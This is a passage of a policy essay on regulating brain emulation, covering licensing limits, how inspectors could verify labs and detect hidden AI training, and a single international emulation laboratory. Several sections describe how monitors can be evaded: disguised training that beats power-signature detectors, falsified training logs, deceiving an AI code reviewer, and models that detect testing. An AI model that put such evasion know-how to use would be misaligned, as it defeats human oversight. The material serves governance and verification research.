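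Embryo models also make it harder to count days. In 2023 a group led by Jacob Hanna at the Weizmann Institute in Israel reported a model that reached roughly the stage of a 14-day embryo after eight days of growth. If the law counted from the day the cells came together, the group could have continued for six more days. Scientists might also design a model that never forms a primitive streak but develops features that appear later in an embryo.

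In July 2024 PET and Cambridge Reproduction, a research network at the University of Cambridge, published a voluntary code of practice for work on stem cell-based embryo models. It prohibits placing a model in the womb of a person or an animal, or growing one into a viable organism. It sets no common time limit. Instead, a committee reviews each project, and researchers must justify how long they want to grow a model. Case-by-case review suits models that develop in different ways, but it lacks the certainty that Warnock valued, and breaking the code is not in itself a crime.

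Ministers could bring embryo models under the Act through regulations, without a new Act of Parliament, if developments in science made this necessary or desirable. They would then have to say how closely a model must resemble an embryo before the law applies. *Embryo research and stem cells in France* (Willows, 2026) discusses France's next bioethics law, where the country may face a similar choice.

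### What a rule for emulations could borrow

These rules were written for embryo research, so any lesson for brain emulation is an inference. The HFEA's procedure is the easier part to adopt. Before an emulation project starts, an agency could ask the questions about scale and less risky methods that the court asked Japan only after its programme had begun. Four months would be a reasonable wait for a three-year project licence.

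A fixed limit is harder to transfer because three features of embryo research make the 14-day rule relatively easy to enforce.

| Embryo research | Brain emulation |
|---|---|
| A visible event, the primitive streak, with a date as a backstop | No obvious equivalent |
| Few laboratories have donated embryos and can culture them for two weeks | True of human emulations, which need thousands of GPUs, but not of fly models |
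| Each embryo is a physical object that ages at its own pace | A model is a file that people can copy, pause, restore or speed up |

A simple count of days would not work for emulations, because they can be sped up, copied, paused and restored from backups. At a hundred times natural speed, an emulation would live through 14 days in less than three and a half hours. A hundred copies running for 14 simulated days each would together accumulate almost four years of experience. A law could reasonably exclude time when an emulation is paused, as the Act does for a frozen embryo. But restoring a backup should not reset the count, because the researchers would keep whatever they had learned from the earlier run. The limit would have to apply to the total simulated time across all copies and restarts.

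The best marker is probably the first lasting change that a human emulation's own learning rule makes to a synapse. This is somewhat like the primitive streak, after which an embryo can no longer become twins. Two copies of an emulation with fixed synapses are interchangeable whenever a laboratory restarts them from the same state. Once copies begin to store different memories, they start to become different individuals. An inspector could see the synaptic change in the emulation's stored values.

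To cover cases in which the inspector can't be sure, the law could treat any human emulation as one that learns once it has run for a total of ten simulated minutes, even if its synapses appear fixed. This would also limit a laboratory that used written notes in place of memory. At the earlier estimate of 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ operations a second, ten minutes takes 6 × 10¹⁹ to 6 × 10²⁰ operations, which the facility's computing records should show.

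A ten-minute limit would be partly arbitrary, like the 14-day limit. The essay that opposes emulation research contains a guess that an emulation unable to form memories would differ noticeably from its original after about ten minutes. That is much weaker support than Warnock had, because embryologists had observed the primitive streak and nobody has observed a human emulation.

The marker also couldn't be an absolute limit. Embryo researchers can do a great deal of useful work before day 14, but people who hope an emulation will help with AI safety want it to learn and work for years. When an emulation reached the marker, the ordinary licence would have to expire, and the laboratory would need permission from a higher authority to continue.

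No marker of this kind would control research into the brain's learning rule, because a team could discover the rule from slices of tissue or a small animal model without running a human emulation.

For that research, an agency would have to judge each project individually. The eighth aim on the HFEA's list shows why the permitted purposes would need careful wording. An equivalent clause for neuroscience, allowing work that increases knowledge of how brains function, would permit the search for learning rules that a moratorium might be intended to restrict.

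British law also makes it easier to tighten the rules than to relax them. Ministers can widen the definition of an embryo by regulation, but only Parliament can extend the 14 days. A moratorium could likewise let its agency restrict a newly discovered kind of brain model at once, but require member governments to agree to raise any limit. Useful research would sometimes have to wait years, as embryologists who want to work beyond day 14 have found.

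## How inspectors could check an emulation project

A licence does little unless the agency that grants it can find out what the laboratory does. For an emulation project, the agency would need to know whether the laboratory does the work it declared, whether it also does undeclared work, and whether its results reach AI developers. These are separate problems, because a laboratory could use its chips only to fit the model of mouse cortex described in its licence and still lose an employee who takes the learning rule to an AI company.

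Most methods come from proposals for checking large AI training runs. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed that AI chips occasionally save a snapshot of the network they are training, that developers keep records showing how they produced it, and that governments track chip sales. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) concluded that many of the ideal technical methods were not yet feasible, but that physical access to data centres could often replace them.

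*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates checking declared computation from searching for undeclared computation. Its scheme tracks how chips are used, so it wouldn't show whether somebody had passed on an idea. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check restrictions on research, which is closer to what an emulation agency would need. It also cites work by Harack and colleagues (2025) on monitoring what chips do.

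| Method | What it can show | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register and inspection | How much computing power a laboratory has | Feasible for large sites, doubtful for small ones |
| Classifying workloads | Whether chips are training a model or running one | Early experiments |
| Re-running sampled training steps | Whether the logged code and data produced the model | Needs more research |
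| Tracing parameters to tissue images | Whether measured values came from a brain | Tracing tools exist, but not an inspection procedure |
| Embedded auditors | Daily work and changes of plan | Feasible with enough qualified people |
| Staff interviews | Contradictions between accounts | Feasible, but of uncertain value |
| Whistleblower protection | Violations that insiders know about | Feasible, but of uncertain value |
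| Challenge inspections | What is at a suspected site | Precedent in the chemical weapons treaty, though no country has used it |

### Checking the declared work

A training run repeats the same kind of step many thousands of times. If the laboratory logs its code, its data and the model's parameters at regular intervals, an inspector can choose a few steps at random, repeat them on a trusted computer and compare the results. If a share *f* of the logged steps are false and the inspector checks *k* of them, the chance of finding at least one false step is

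1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*.

Inspectors have to sample many more steps to catch a small falsification than a large one. Suppose a run has 100,000 steps and 5 percent of the log is false. An inspector who checks 60 steps has a 95 percent chance of finding a false one. If 0.1 percent of the log is false, the same sample gives only a 6 percent chance, and the inspector would have to check about 3,000 steps to reach 95 percent.

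Repeating an honestly reported step doesn't always give exactly the same result, because fast AI hardware can add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently. *OVIG* (2026) proposes comparing the gradients, which determine how each step changes the parameters, and accepting small differences. Cryptographic proofs could offer stronger guarantees, but they still require too much computation for routine training of large models, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates proofs of training as still needing research. Inspectors may have to accept larger differences for spiking models than for ordinary networks, because a tiny difference in voltage can decide whether a neuron fires. They could limit this problem by repeating very short stretches of a simulation.

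A successful re-run shows that the log is accurate, but inspectors still have to check whether the logged work was permitted. For a connectome-constrained network, they should be able to confirm from the code that the measured wiring stayed fixed and that the fitting target was the one in the licence. Scher suggests having an AI system read a laboratory's code and experiment logs and report only possible violations. Inspectors would need to know that the system had seen all the relevant code and that nobody had deceived it.

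Measured parameters have no training step to repeat, so inspectors would have to return to the tissue images. They could choose connections at random and trace both cells again. If 60 randomly chosen connections were all correct, the inspectors could be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 5 percent of all connections were wrong. Sixty connections can involve as many as 120 neurons. At the proofreading rates Schons gives, tracing that many would take 40 to 60 hours in a fly but 4,800 hours or more in a mouse, which is over two years' work for one person. Checking only the stretch of each cell near the chosen synapse would be quicker, but it would miss a synapse that the laboratory had attached to the wrong neuron. Inspectors also could not learn from tracing what the laboratory did with the finished model.

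Auditors who work at the laboratory every day could see much of what the logs leave out. Article IX of the MIRI draft agreement (Scher et al.) lists such auditors among the methods its technical body could adopt. The United States and China would provide them for selected high-risk organisations, including former AI research organisations and "projects difficult to distinguish from Restricted Research". Almost any emulation project that trains networks or studies learning would fit that description. Officials could then let the project continue under observation instead of banning it because it is hard to classify.

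Inspections could be modeled on those of American nuclear regulators, who have stationed full-time inspectors at every power plant since 1978. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk by Scher (2025), describes inspectors who walk around the plant, interview people and check the daily logs. An auditor at an emulation laboratory could attend the meetings where the team decides which version of a model to keep. If the team began to favor versions that score better on tasks over versions that match the animal more closely, the auditor might notice months before anyone examined the records.

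Auditing an emulation project would be harder than inspecting a reactor, where many of the safe limits are known in advance. An auditor would have to understand both neuroscience and machine learning well enough to recognise an important discovery, possibly before the laboratory did. Fewer than 500 people work directly on emulation, and many of them would know the researchers they audited.

### Looking for undeclared work

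Inspectors looking for undeclared work would start with the chips. The MIRI draft agreement would require each country to register every cluster above the limit of 16 H100s, listing the location, type and number of its chips, and their serial numbers where available. Countries would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests that inspectors match each chip's identifier to the declared inventory, and cites the seals that nuclear inspectors use to detect undeclared movement of material.

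The register would show how much computation a laboratory could do. Inspectors could then estimate from its electricity use how much it actually did, and subtract the declared work. In a large facility, even a small error would matter. Twenty thousand H100s, about the number of GPUs Schons expects a human emulation to need, could perform 6 × 10²⁶ operations in a year at full rated speed. A 5 percent margin of error in the inspectors' estimate could conceal 3 × 10²⁵ operations, thirty times the MIRI draft agreement's upper limit for a training run.

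Power use can also show what kind of work the chips are doing. In large training runs, the chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results, typically about once a second, so the facility's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a program that follows this rhythm even when it drifts. When the operator did not try to hide the training, the program detected at least 96 percent of runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. Against the most effective disguise tested, it still detected at least 87 percent of runs within a day. In small-scale training, that disguise required 93 to 267 percent more computation to reach the same result. These findings are encouraging, but all the power readings were simulated.

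In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor to a real GPU's power supply and recorded 23.4 hours of current. A monitor learned only from examples of permitted work (running a language model or idling) and flagged everything else. It detected all 188 test episodes of hidden training, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. Two earlier classifiers that learned from examples of training did worse. They were 97 and 98 percent accurate in ordinary tests, but one detected only 43 percent of training when it was disguised in a way the classifier had not learned.

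A monitor that works well on one chip could still overwhelm the inspectors of a large facility. If each GPU triggered one false alarm every 8.8 hours, 20,000 GPUs would produce about 2,300 an hour. That rate is based on a single alarm, so it is not reliable, but inspectors would still need a way to combine the readings before acting on them.

A more basic difficulty is that an emulation laboratory may have permission to train models. Kimpson found that if the recordings of permitted work include training, the monitor can miss hidden training without giving any sign that it has failed. The method is therefore better suited to a facility licensed only to segment images or run finished emulations. Even there, inspectors should regularly test the monitor with known training. They would also need to learn what an emulation's power use looks like, because the facility-level detector responds to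 any regular cycle. A brain simulation also alternates between calculating and exchanging spikes, though usually much faster than once a second.

Another approach is to record a fingerprint of all data entering and leaving a cluster. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) presents this as evidence that no undeclared work ran there. The paper leaves the rules for permitted work to regulators, and its method is not designed to find hidden chips.

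An agency looking for a hidden laboratory would depend mostly on what people tell it. Under Article IX, the United States and China could interview researchers who used to work on restricted topics or who work on closely related ones, with the researcher's own government present to prevent misconduct. Inspectors could separately ask several members of a team why they trained so many versions of a model, then compare the answers with the logs. These interviews would reveal less if the people questioned lie well. Scher lists polygraphs as a method but notes that scientists have not established that they work for screening, so a failed test should never be enough to revoke a licence.

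Whistleblowers could report a secret project that no inspector knew to look for. The MIRI draft agreement would forbid retaliation against them, cancel any confidentiality contract that prevented them from reporting, and offer asylum to them and their families. Scher also suggests paying them. He cites the American financial regulator, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

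The sampling formula shows why insider reporting works better for large projects. Suppose each person who knows of a violation has a 2 percent chance of reporting it, independently of the others. If 150 people know, roughly the number of scientists who mapped the cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, the chance that at least one reports it is 95 percent. If five people know, it is about 10 percent. In practice, people influence each other, and only a few of a large project's staff may know its real purpose.

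If the agency received credible information about a site, a country could request a challenge inspection. Under the MIRI draft agreement, the host country would have to grant access within 24 hours of the decision to inspect, and officials could watch the site in the meantime. But the decision requires consensus on the executive council, whose first members would be the United States and China, so each could apparently block an inspection of its own laboratories. The draft also limits challenge inspections to 20 a year in any one country. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better rule, which gives the inspected country no right of refusal, although no country has yet requested a challenge inspection under it. An emulation agency could avoid such a veto at declared laboratories by making unannounced visits a condition of the licence.

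### Keeping results out of AI development

Even perfect supervision of an emulation laboratory wouldn't show what its former employees did elsewhere. The most useful place to look for leaked discoveries may be the companies that could benefit from them. Under the MIRI draft agreement, inspectors would examine the code for any training run above 10²² FLOP and allow only techniques on an approved list. If an AI company used a learning rule that emulation researchers had found, the inspectors would see an unapproved technique and could stop the run without knowing where the rule came from.

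Scher considers this kind of review especially valuable because a secret project might want to use a large monitored cluster for its final training run. The review wouldn't cover training that used a learning rule efficient enough to stay below 10²² FLOP. Inspectors could also test AI models for improvements that the declared training doesn't explain. Scher warns that such tests can only prompt an investigation, because researchers can't reliably predict how capable a training run will make a model, and some models can detect when they are being tested.

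Within the emulation laboratory, the agency could record who had copied a model or read a sensitive result. Article IX would also require each country to set up a secure channel for reporting accidental discoveries. A team that unexpectedly found a very efficient learning rule could then report it without admitting to a violation.

Article IX also allows officials to monitor the employment of people who have worked on restricted topics. Monitoring might reveal that a specialist in cortical learning had joined an AI company, though it wouldn't show what the specialist told colleagues. Paying people to stay in permitted research might work better. Scher and colleagues cite the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work. An emulation agency could offer long contracts to the few people who knew the most sensitive results.

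### Why most flagged projects could be honest

Suppose that 2 of 100 declared emulation projects are disguised AI projects, and that an audit detects 80 percent of disguised projects and wrongly flags 10 percent of genuine ones. On average, it would flag 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 disguised projects and 98 × 0.1 = 9.8 genuine ones. About six of every seven flagged projects would be genuine, even though the audit classifies about 90 percent of all projects correctly.

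The agency could add a second audit with the same error rates. If the two audits make mistakes independently, the results depend on whether the agency acts when either audit flags a project or only when both do.

| Rule | Disguised projects flagged | Honest projects flagged | Disguised share of flagged projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| One audit | 1.6 | 9.8 | 14% |
| Both audits must flag the project | 1.28 | 0.98 | 57% |
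| Either audit may flag the project | 1.92 | 18.6 | 9% |

Requiring both flags would cut the number of honest projects under suspicion by 90%, but the agency would miss an average of 0.72 disguised projects instead of 0.4. Acting on either flag would catch nearly every disguised project but put almost a fifth of the honest ones under suspicion.

These figures assume that the two audits are independent, and the agency would have to make them so. If both relied on the same falsified log, the second could repeat the first one's mistake and add almost nothing. It would be better to re-run training steps and then interview staff, or to trace tissue samples and then compare the project's electricity use with its declared work.

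The agency also shouldn't treat every flag alike. Baker and colleagues suggest responding to ambiguous evidence first with a request for clarification, then with a focused investigation, then with closer monitoring, and finally with a temporary pause or a partial penalty. The agency could question an emulation project after one flag and suspend it after a second, independent one. Graduated responses matter more when audits are repeated, because the chance of a false flag grows with each audit. With a 10 percent false-flag rate and independent errors, an honest project audited every year would have a 65 percent chance of at least one false flag in ten years, so few laboratories would start a project if a single flag would end it.

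### Why small models and ideas are harder to check

Scher and colleagues think data centres with 100,000 AI chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about those with 1,000, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite hard to find. An agency could therefore expect to find an undeclared human emulation, but probably not a simple mouse emulation that needed only about 20 GPUs. This is one argument for concentrating human emulation at a single site.

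Large projects also give inspectors more evidence because they have more staff who might talk, more purchases to trace and longer logs to sample. Baker and colleagues limit their scheme to work that uses thousands of AI chips for several months, partly because checking smaller computers would be much more intrusive. Most current emulation research uses far less computing power than that.

Ideas are harder still to check. Scher cites a study that found researchers had developed about half of the algorithmic innovations in two large language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight H100s. Scher calls this amount effectively undetectable, and the MIRI draft agreement would allow twice as much in an undeclared cluster. A brain's learning rule might take even less computing power to discover if most of the evidence came from experiments on living tissue.

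A small secret project may accomplish less than this suggests. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail at larger scale, and researchers often need a large run to find out which ones are worth keeping. Scher also guesses that criminal penalties would reduce work on frontier AI to between 1 and 10 percent of its previous level. Fewer people would be producing ideas, though those who remained might be the most determined.

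Methods that rely on people will also become less useful if AI systems take over more of the research. A secret project that used mainly AI systems would have few employees to interview and few potential whistleblowers. In his 2025 talk, Scher called verification of a research ban one of the weak points of MIRI's plan, and in his 2026 paper he was still uncertain how easy it would be. For emulation, that uncertainty matters most in research on learning, where the agency would have the least physical evidence.

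### Trade secrets, patient data and surveillance

A company could reasonably object that inspectors would learn its trade secrets. Under the MIRI draft agreement, American and Chinese inspectors would see all the code and data for a monitored training run. An inspector who recognised a powerful learning rule might also report it to a government that wanted to use it.

The draft would require that inspectors be supervised and that a record be kept of what they viewed, and it would forbid them to take data off the site. These rules would protect files better than ideas, because inspectors can remember what they see. Baker and colleagues describe technical ways to reveal less. In confidential computing, the laboratory and the inspectors each supply encrypted information to hardware that runs only a program both have approved and releases only the result. The inspectors could then test the model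 without seeing it or showing the laboratory the test in advance. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, but Baker and colleagues expect current versions to be hackable. The two sides could instead build a small computing cluster, guarded by both, that would release little more than a verdict.

Another objection is that people who let researchers record their brains may not have agreed to let foreign officials examine the recordings. The draft's safeguards are meant to cover health information, and inspectors could often work with samples from which the laboratory had removed names. But removing names would offer little protection for a detailed scan of a whole human brain, because the scan itself might contain enough information to identify the person. Consent forms for human scans should therefore describe the inspections.

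A running human emulation needs more protection than a medical file, because its stored values might contain private memories. Inspectors can sometimes avoid reading those memories. To check that an emulation with fixed synapses has not changed, they could compare a hash, a short code calculated from the stored values, with one they recorded earlier. If even one value had changed, the hash would almost certainly be different. The hash of an emulation that learns would keep changing, so inspectors would have to rely more on its training records and on interviews, including with the emulation itself.

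The objection about surveillance is the hardest to answer. Scher's list includes secure offices where employees can't bring their own phones, and software that monitors their work devices. He warns that governments could misuse such methods for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. The emulation field is so small that an agency could end up watching nearly everyone in it, and some scientists would probably leave.

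Scher and colleagues reply that unrestricted AI development carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule, because it could give a few people control of superintelligence. Even if they are right, that is a reason to accept some verification but not every method on the list. An agency could restrict routine monitoring to licensed projects and work accounts, and require a judge's approval before searching a home or a private device. Scher suggests an international judge appointed with the host country's consent. The agency could also ask departing staff to report new jobs in AI for a fixed number of years instead of tracking them indefinitely.

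Whistleblowing requires much less surveillance than these methods, but in a field this small, a detailed report about one experiment could reveal who wrote it. The MIRI draft agreement would extend its whistleblower protections to contractors and suppliers. If the agency encouraged them to report too, a laboratory would find it harder to work out which of its scientists had spoken.

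## Confining human emulation to one international laboratory

A licensing agency would have to judge the purpose of every human emulation project, and its audits would often flag honest ones. A treaty could avoid much of that work by allowing human emulation at only one site, which the member countries would jointly own and run. Anyone who emulated a human brain elsewhere, or scanned one in enough detail to emulate it, would break the treaty whatever their reasons.

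If human emulation were confined to one laboratory, inspectors would mostly need to find out where work was happening, which is easier than finding out its purpose. Nobody outside the laboratory would gain anything by calling an AI project an emulation, because the ordinary limits on AI would apply anyway. The agency would still need to define a human emulation, because a company might run one in a data centre and claim it was an old AI model.

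### The atomic plan of 1946

The idea comes from the first proposals for controlling nuclear weapons. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, which consultants wrote for the US State Department in 1946, rejected a system in which countries promised not to build bombs and inspectors checked that they kept the promise. Under such a system, a country could run mines and reactors lawfully while diverting some of the product. The consultants instead proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium and thorium, do all the mining, and run every plant that could make material for a bomb.

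Under this plan, a country that opened its own uranium mine would break the rules even if it only wanted fuel for a power station. The consultants expected inspectors to spot a forbidden operation much more easily than the misuse of a lawful one. They also thought the chain of work from mine to bomb was too large to hide.

Emulating a human brain would be hard to hide too. A human brain is about 1.2 million cubic millimetres, the volume of 2,400 mouse brains. At the resolution assumed earlier for a mouse, the images would fill about 10²¹ bytes, and tracing the cells would take about 10²⁷ FLOP even with the more efficient software that E11 Bio claims to have. Twenty thousand H100s at full speed would take a year and a half to do the tracing alone. But emulation researchers are trying to develop better microscopes and software, which would make a secret project easier.

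The Authority would have done its own research on explosives, so that it would be the first to know if a discovery made some other material dangerous. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* left most other research, and the safer kinds of reactor, to individual countries under licence. The Authority's scientists would have visited national laboratories as both colleagues and inspectors. An emulation agency could use the same arrangement to find qualified inspectors, who would otherwise be scarce. But a visiting scientist who knew how the brain learns might give the secret away while advising a university.

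The plan also relied on denaturing, which meant altering uranium or plutonium to make it unsuitable for bombs before leasing it to countries. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* records that scientists soon had to issue a second statement because the public had misunderstood how much safety this offered. In 1962 the United States successfully tested a bomb made with reactor-grade plutonium. Releasing an emulation with fixed synapses would carry a similar risk, because another laboratory could add a learning rule to it. The international laboratory should therefore keep all its human models, including those that can't learn.

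Nobody tested the plan because the talks at the United Nations failed. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to give up its bombs before international controls began, while the United States wanted the controls first.

### One chemical plant in each country

The Chemical Weapons Convention takes a more modest approach. Its *Annex on Implementation and Verification* generally requires a country that makes the most dangerous chemicals for permitted purposes to do so at a "single small-scale facility", so the limit is one in each country rather than one in the world.

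The treaty limits the facility's equipment as well as its stock. No reaction vessel may hold more than 100 litres, the vessels larger than 5 litres may hold no more than 500 litres combined, and the production lines may not be set up to run continuously. The operators therefore couldn't quickly switch to making an arsenal. A country must send a detailed description of a new facility, with diagrams and an equipment inventory, at least 180 days before it opens.

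An emulation laboratory could limit its network connection in the same way. If a human emulation needs 20,000 GPUs mainly for their memory, and each has 80 gigabytes, the emulation occupies at most 1.6 petabytes. A thief could copy that in about 15 days over a 10-gigabit connection but would need 40 years over a 10-megabit one. Inspectors could check the cables much as they check the size of a vessel. They would also have to watch for disks, since a few dozen large ones would hold the whole emulation.

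The chemical treaty allows some production elsewhere. A country may approve one other facility for protective purposes and further facilities for research or medicine, each making up to 10 kilograms a year. Laboratories that make less than 100 grams a year for research or medicine don't have to declare their production.

A treaty on emulation would need a similar allowance, because hospitals and universities have good reasons to study human brain tissue. It could let each laboratory image up to 10 cubic millimetres of any one person's brain at a resolution that shows synapses. Even if a hundred laboratories secretly combined their allowances on one brain, they would image less than a thousandth of it. The limit wouldn't affect ordinary hospital scans, which don't show synapses.

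### The two smallpox laboratories

Smallpox is the closest working precedent. Only two laboratories may keep the live virus: the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta and VECTOR, near Novosibirsk in Russia. A World Health Organization (WHO) committee, described in WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*, oversees all research that uses the virus. But each laboratory belongs to its own government. After inspecting the American one, WHO (2017) stated that the CDC remained responsible for safety and asked it to submit a plan of improvements within 30 days.

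WHO must inspect each laboratory every two years, but its *Variola virus repository safety inspections* lists no visit to VECTOR between February 2019 and October 2023, a period that included the Covid-19 pandemic and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Inspectors returned to VECTOR in November 2025. WHO (2026) reports that inspectors found nothing that needed immediate correction at the CDC in spring 2026.

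The inspectors usually come after a laboratory has shut down for annual maintenance, when they can enter rooms that are otherwise hard to reach. This works well for checking for virus leaks but poorly for finding out what experiments people are doing. An emulation laboratory would need inspectors who worked there all year, which would also make long gaps between inspections less likely.

In July 2014, government employees clearing a storage room in Bethesda, Maryland, found old vials labelled "variola", the name of the smallpox virus. Worthy News' *Vials of smallpox virus found where they shouldn’t have been* reports that the room belonged to a Food and Drug Administration laboratory. A rule based on location makes a violation easy to recognize, because nobody has to investigate why the material is there, but the violation can still go unnoticed, as it did here for decades.

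Governments have also failed to agree on when the two laboratories should destroy their stocks. The World Health Assembly set a date in 1996 but repeatedly postponed it to allow more research on treatments and vaccines, as Forbes' *Will Destruction Of Smallpox Virus Get Postponed Again?* recounts. The Scientist's *We'd Better Think Twice Before Eradicating All Smallpox Virus Stocks* gives an older argument for keeping the virus, that destroying civilian stocks would not settle doubts about secret military work. The physical stocks now matter less because cheap DNA synthesis might let a laboratory rebuild the virus from its published genetic sequence.

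The members of an emulation laboratory should agree before it opens on what would make them close it and what would then happen to the emulations. A dispute over whether to delete the emulations could be even harder to settle than the one over destroying the last smallpox stocks, because deleting the last copy of an emulation might amount to killing someone.

### Proposals for a joint AI laboratory

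People have proposed international laboratories for AI too. In 2023, TIME's *We Can Prevent AI Disaster Like We Prevented Nuclear Catastrophe* described one called MAGIC, which would have the exclusive right to do high-risk research on advanced AI. Others call for a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory. RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) found no consistent view of what that means and distinguished five versions. CERN has no monopoly on physics, so it is useful here only as an example of how states can govern a laboratory together. Each member state has one vote on CERN's council and pays roughly in proportion to its national income.

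More recent work considers who should own such a project. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) compares projects run by companies, by one country and by a group of allies led by the United States. The author expects the allied project to be less secure than a national one but more secure than a company's, and less prone to misuse because several governments would share the decisions. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) warns that a badly secured project under one government could harm national security more than the present arrangement does.

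*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers relaxing a moratorium by allowing a single global project while everyone else stays under the original restrictions. Scher and colleagues make a globally monitored AI project one of their conditions for ending the MIRI draft agreement. An emulation laboratory could open much earlier, while the moratorium was still in full force, and would give governments some experience of running a dangerous project together.

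### What belongs inside

The consultants of 1946 wanted to centralise no more than security required, partly because they feared that the Authority would otherwise become too powerful. On the same principle, the work could be divided like this:

| Only at the international laboratory | Elsewhere, under the ordinary rules and permits |
|---|---|
| Synapse-level scans of human brains, above the small allowance | Microscopes, tissue preparation and segmentation software |
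| Models of a whole human brain, with or without learning | Connectomes of animals, including mice |
| Whole-brain models of other mammals, if they can learn | Worm, fly and larval zebrafish models, and mammal models with fixed synapses |
| Deliberate searches for the brain's learning rule, and tests of candidates as training methods | Experiments on how individual synapses change |

The last row is the hardest to enforce. Inspectors can locate a human scan because it needs tissue and large machines, but someone might derive a learning rule using published experiments and a laptop. Thousands of neuroscientists study synapses for reasons unrelated to AI, and moving them all to one site would be unreasonable. The treaty could require them to report any rule that seemed to work as a general training method and leave further tests to the international laboratory, but compliance would depend largely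 on their honesty.

The boundary would also have to move as knowledge changed. The laboratory's scientists would understand the risks best, but they might want to reserve interesting work for the laboratory, so they should advise the agency and leave the decision to it. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed a similar separation, with a United Nations body, perhaps the Security Council, overseeing the Authority.

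### Departing staff

Guards and slow cables can't stop people from remembering what they have learned. The atomic consultants' *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Oppenheimer, 1946) counts theoretical knowledge as part of the American monopoly and warns that sharing any of it could speed up a rival's work. AI researchers already change employers readily. *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* (Singh) describes leading researchers leaving large firms to start research companies, and cites The Economist's count of 29 new ones in two years, which together raised $23 billion.

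Suppose the laboratory employs 500 people, 5 percent leave each year, and one leaver in 200 passes on something important. Over 20 years there would be 500 departures, and the chance of at least one leak would be

1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 92%.

If only 50 people knew the most sensitive results, 50 departures would occur among them and the chance of a leak would fall to 22 percent. If the sensitive stage also lasted only five years, the chance would be about 6 percent. The leak rate is invented, but the calculation suggests that the laboratory should keep the group small and the sensitive stage short. Under a moratorium, someone who left would also find fewer companies able to use the secret, unless it let them train powerful AI with very few chips.

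### Seizure by the host country

The international staff couldn't defend the laboratory against the country in which it stood. The atomic consultants accepted that the same was true of their plants. They proposed to spread the plants among countries, so that if one government seized the plants on its territory, other countries would still have theirs. They also expected that the government would need a year or more to produce enough weapons with the seized plants to matter in a war.

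A single emulation laboratory would have neither protection. Anyone who controlled the building could copy an emulation in about a day and a half over a 100-gigabit connection.

The host might not need to use force. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* reports that in June 2026 the US government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, and that the company disabled both it and the more powerful Mythos. Leicht (2026) argues in *The Moonshot* that the aim was domestic cybersecurity and that allies lost access as a side effect. If the United States hosted the laboratory, it could similarly exclude foreign scientists without meaning to take the laboratory over.

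As a precaution, the members could put the laboratory in a small country with few AI chips of its own. They could also encrypt the stored emulations and divide the key so that any three of five governments could reconstruct it, while two would learn nothing. Encryption would protect a stored emulation better than a running one, whose values have to be readable in the computer's memory. The machines could erase that memory if someone tampered with them, provided an encrypted backup existed elsewhere.

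Another option is to have two laboratories, as with the remaining stocks of smallpox virus. If the United States hosted one and China the other, neither country could gain a monopoly by seizing the laboratory it hosts. But more people would know the secrets, and the two laboratories might start to compete. One site with an encrypted backup abroad seems better, though China and the United States might each refuse to trust any host.

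### Power over the first emulations

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* warns that a global AI project could become powerful relative to any single country that signed the treaty. An emulation laboratory could too, because if it ran many fast copies of a few people, whoever chose their tasks might control more skilled labour than some governments do.

Equal votes on a council, as at CERN, would stop one large country from deciding alone. But the United States and China would be unlikely to let smaller members outvote them. A compromise would require both countries and two-thirds of all members to approve any increase in the number or speed of emulations, but let a small group of members order a pause. The emulated people should also have an independent representative, because every member government would benefit from their work.

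A single international laboratory would still concentrate power, and its members might all agree to abuse it. Permitting human emulation in many places would spread the power more widely but could produce a race to make more and faster copies. A complete ban would avoid both dangers but give up the benefits.

### Whether a closed project could finish

Science often advances because rival groups try different methods and check each other's results. According to Schons, no existing model includes all the components that an emulation needs, so it would be risky to commit to one approach. If each of four independent approaches had a 20 percent chance of working, a laboratory that tried all four would have a 59 percent chance that at least one worked. The laboratory should therefore give several teams their own budgets and have a separate group test their models. Some delay would matter less during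 a long moratorium than during a race with AI companies.

The 2026 essay against emulation research finds it somewhat implausible that a single, well-funded project would reach a whole human emulation before revealing anything, because the work would be so long and complex that it would probably stall at partial emulations. Even if no details leaked, news that something had worked would encourage others to try it. The essay also says that researchers who work on AI alignment in isolation are unlikely to solve so hard a problem, and the same could be true of emulation.

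An international laboratory could use any microscope, segmentation program or animal connectome that outside researchers produced, while releasing its own results only after review. But outsiders couldn't help its scientists with the most sensitive problems, where they would probably need help most. And if the project stalled, its staff would still know what they had discovered.

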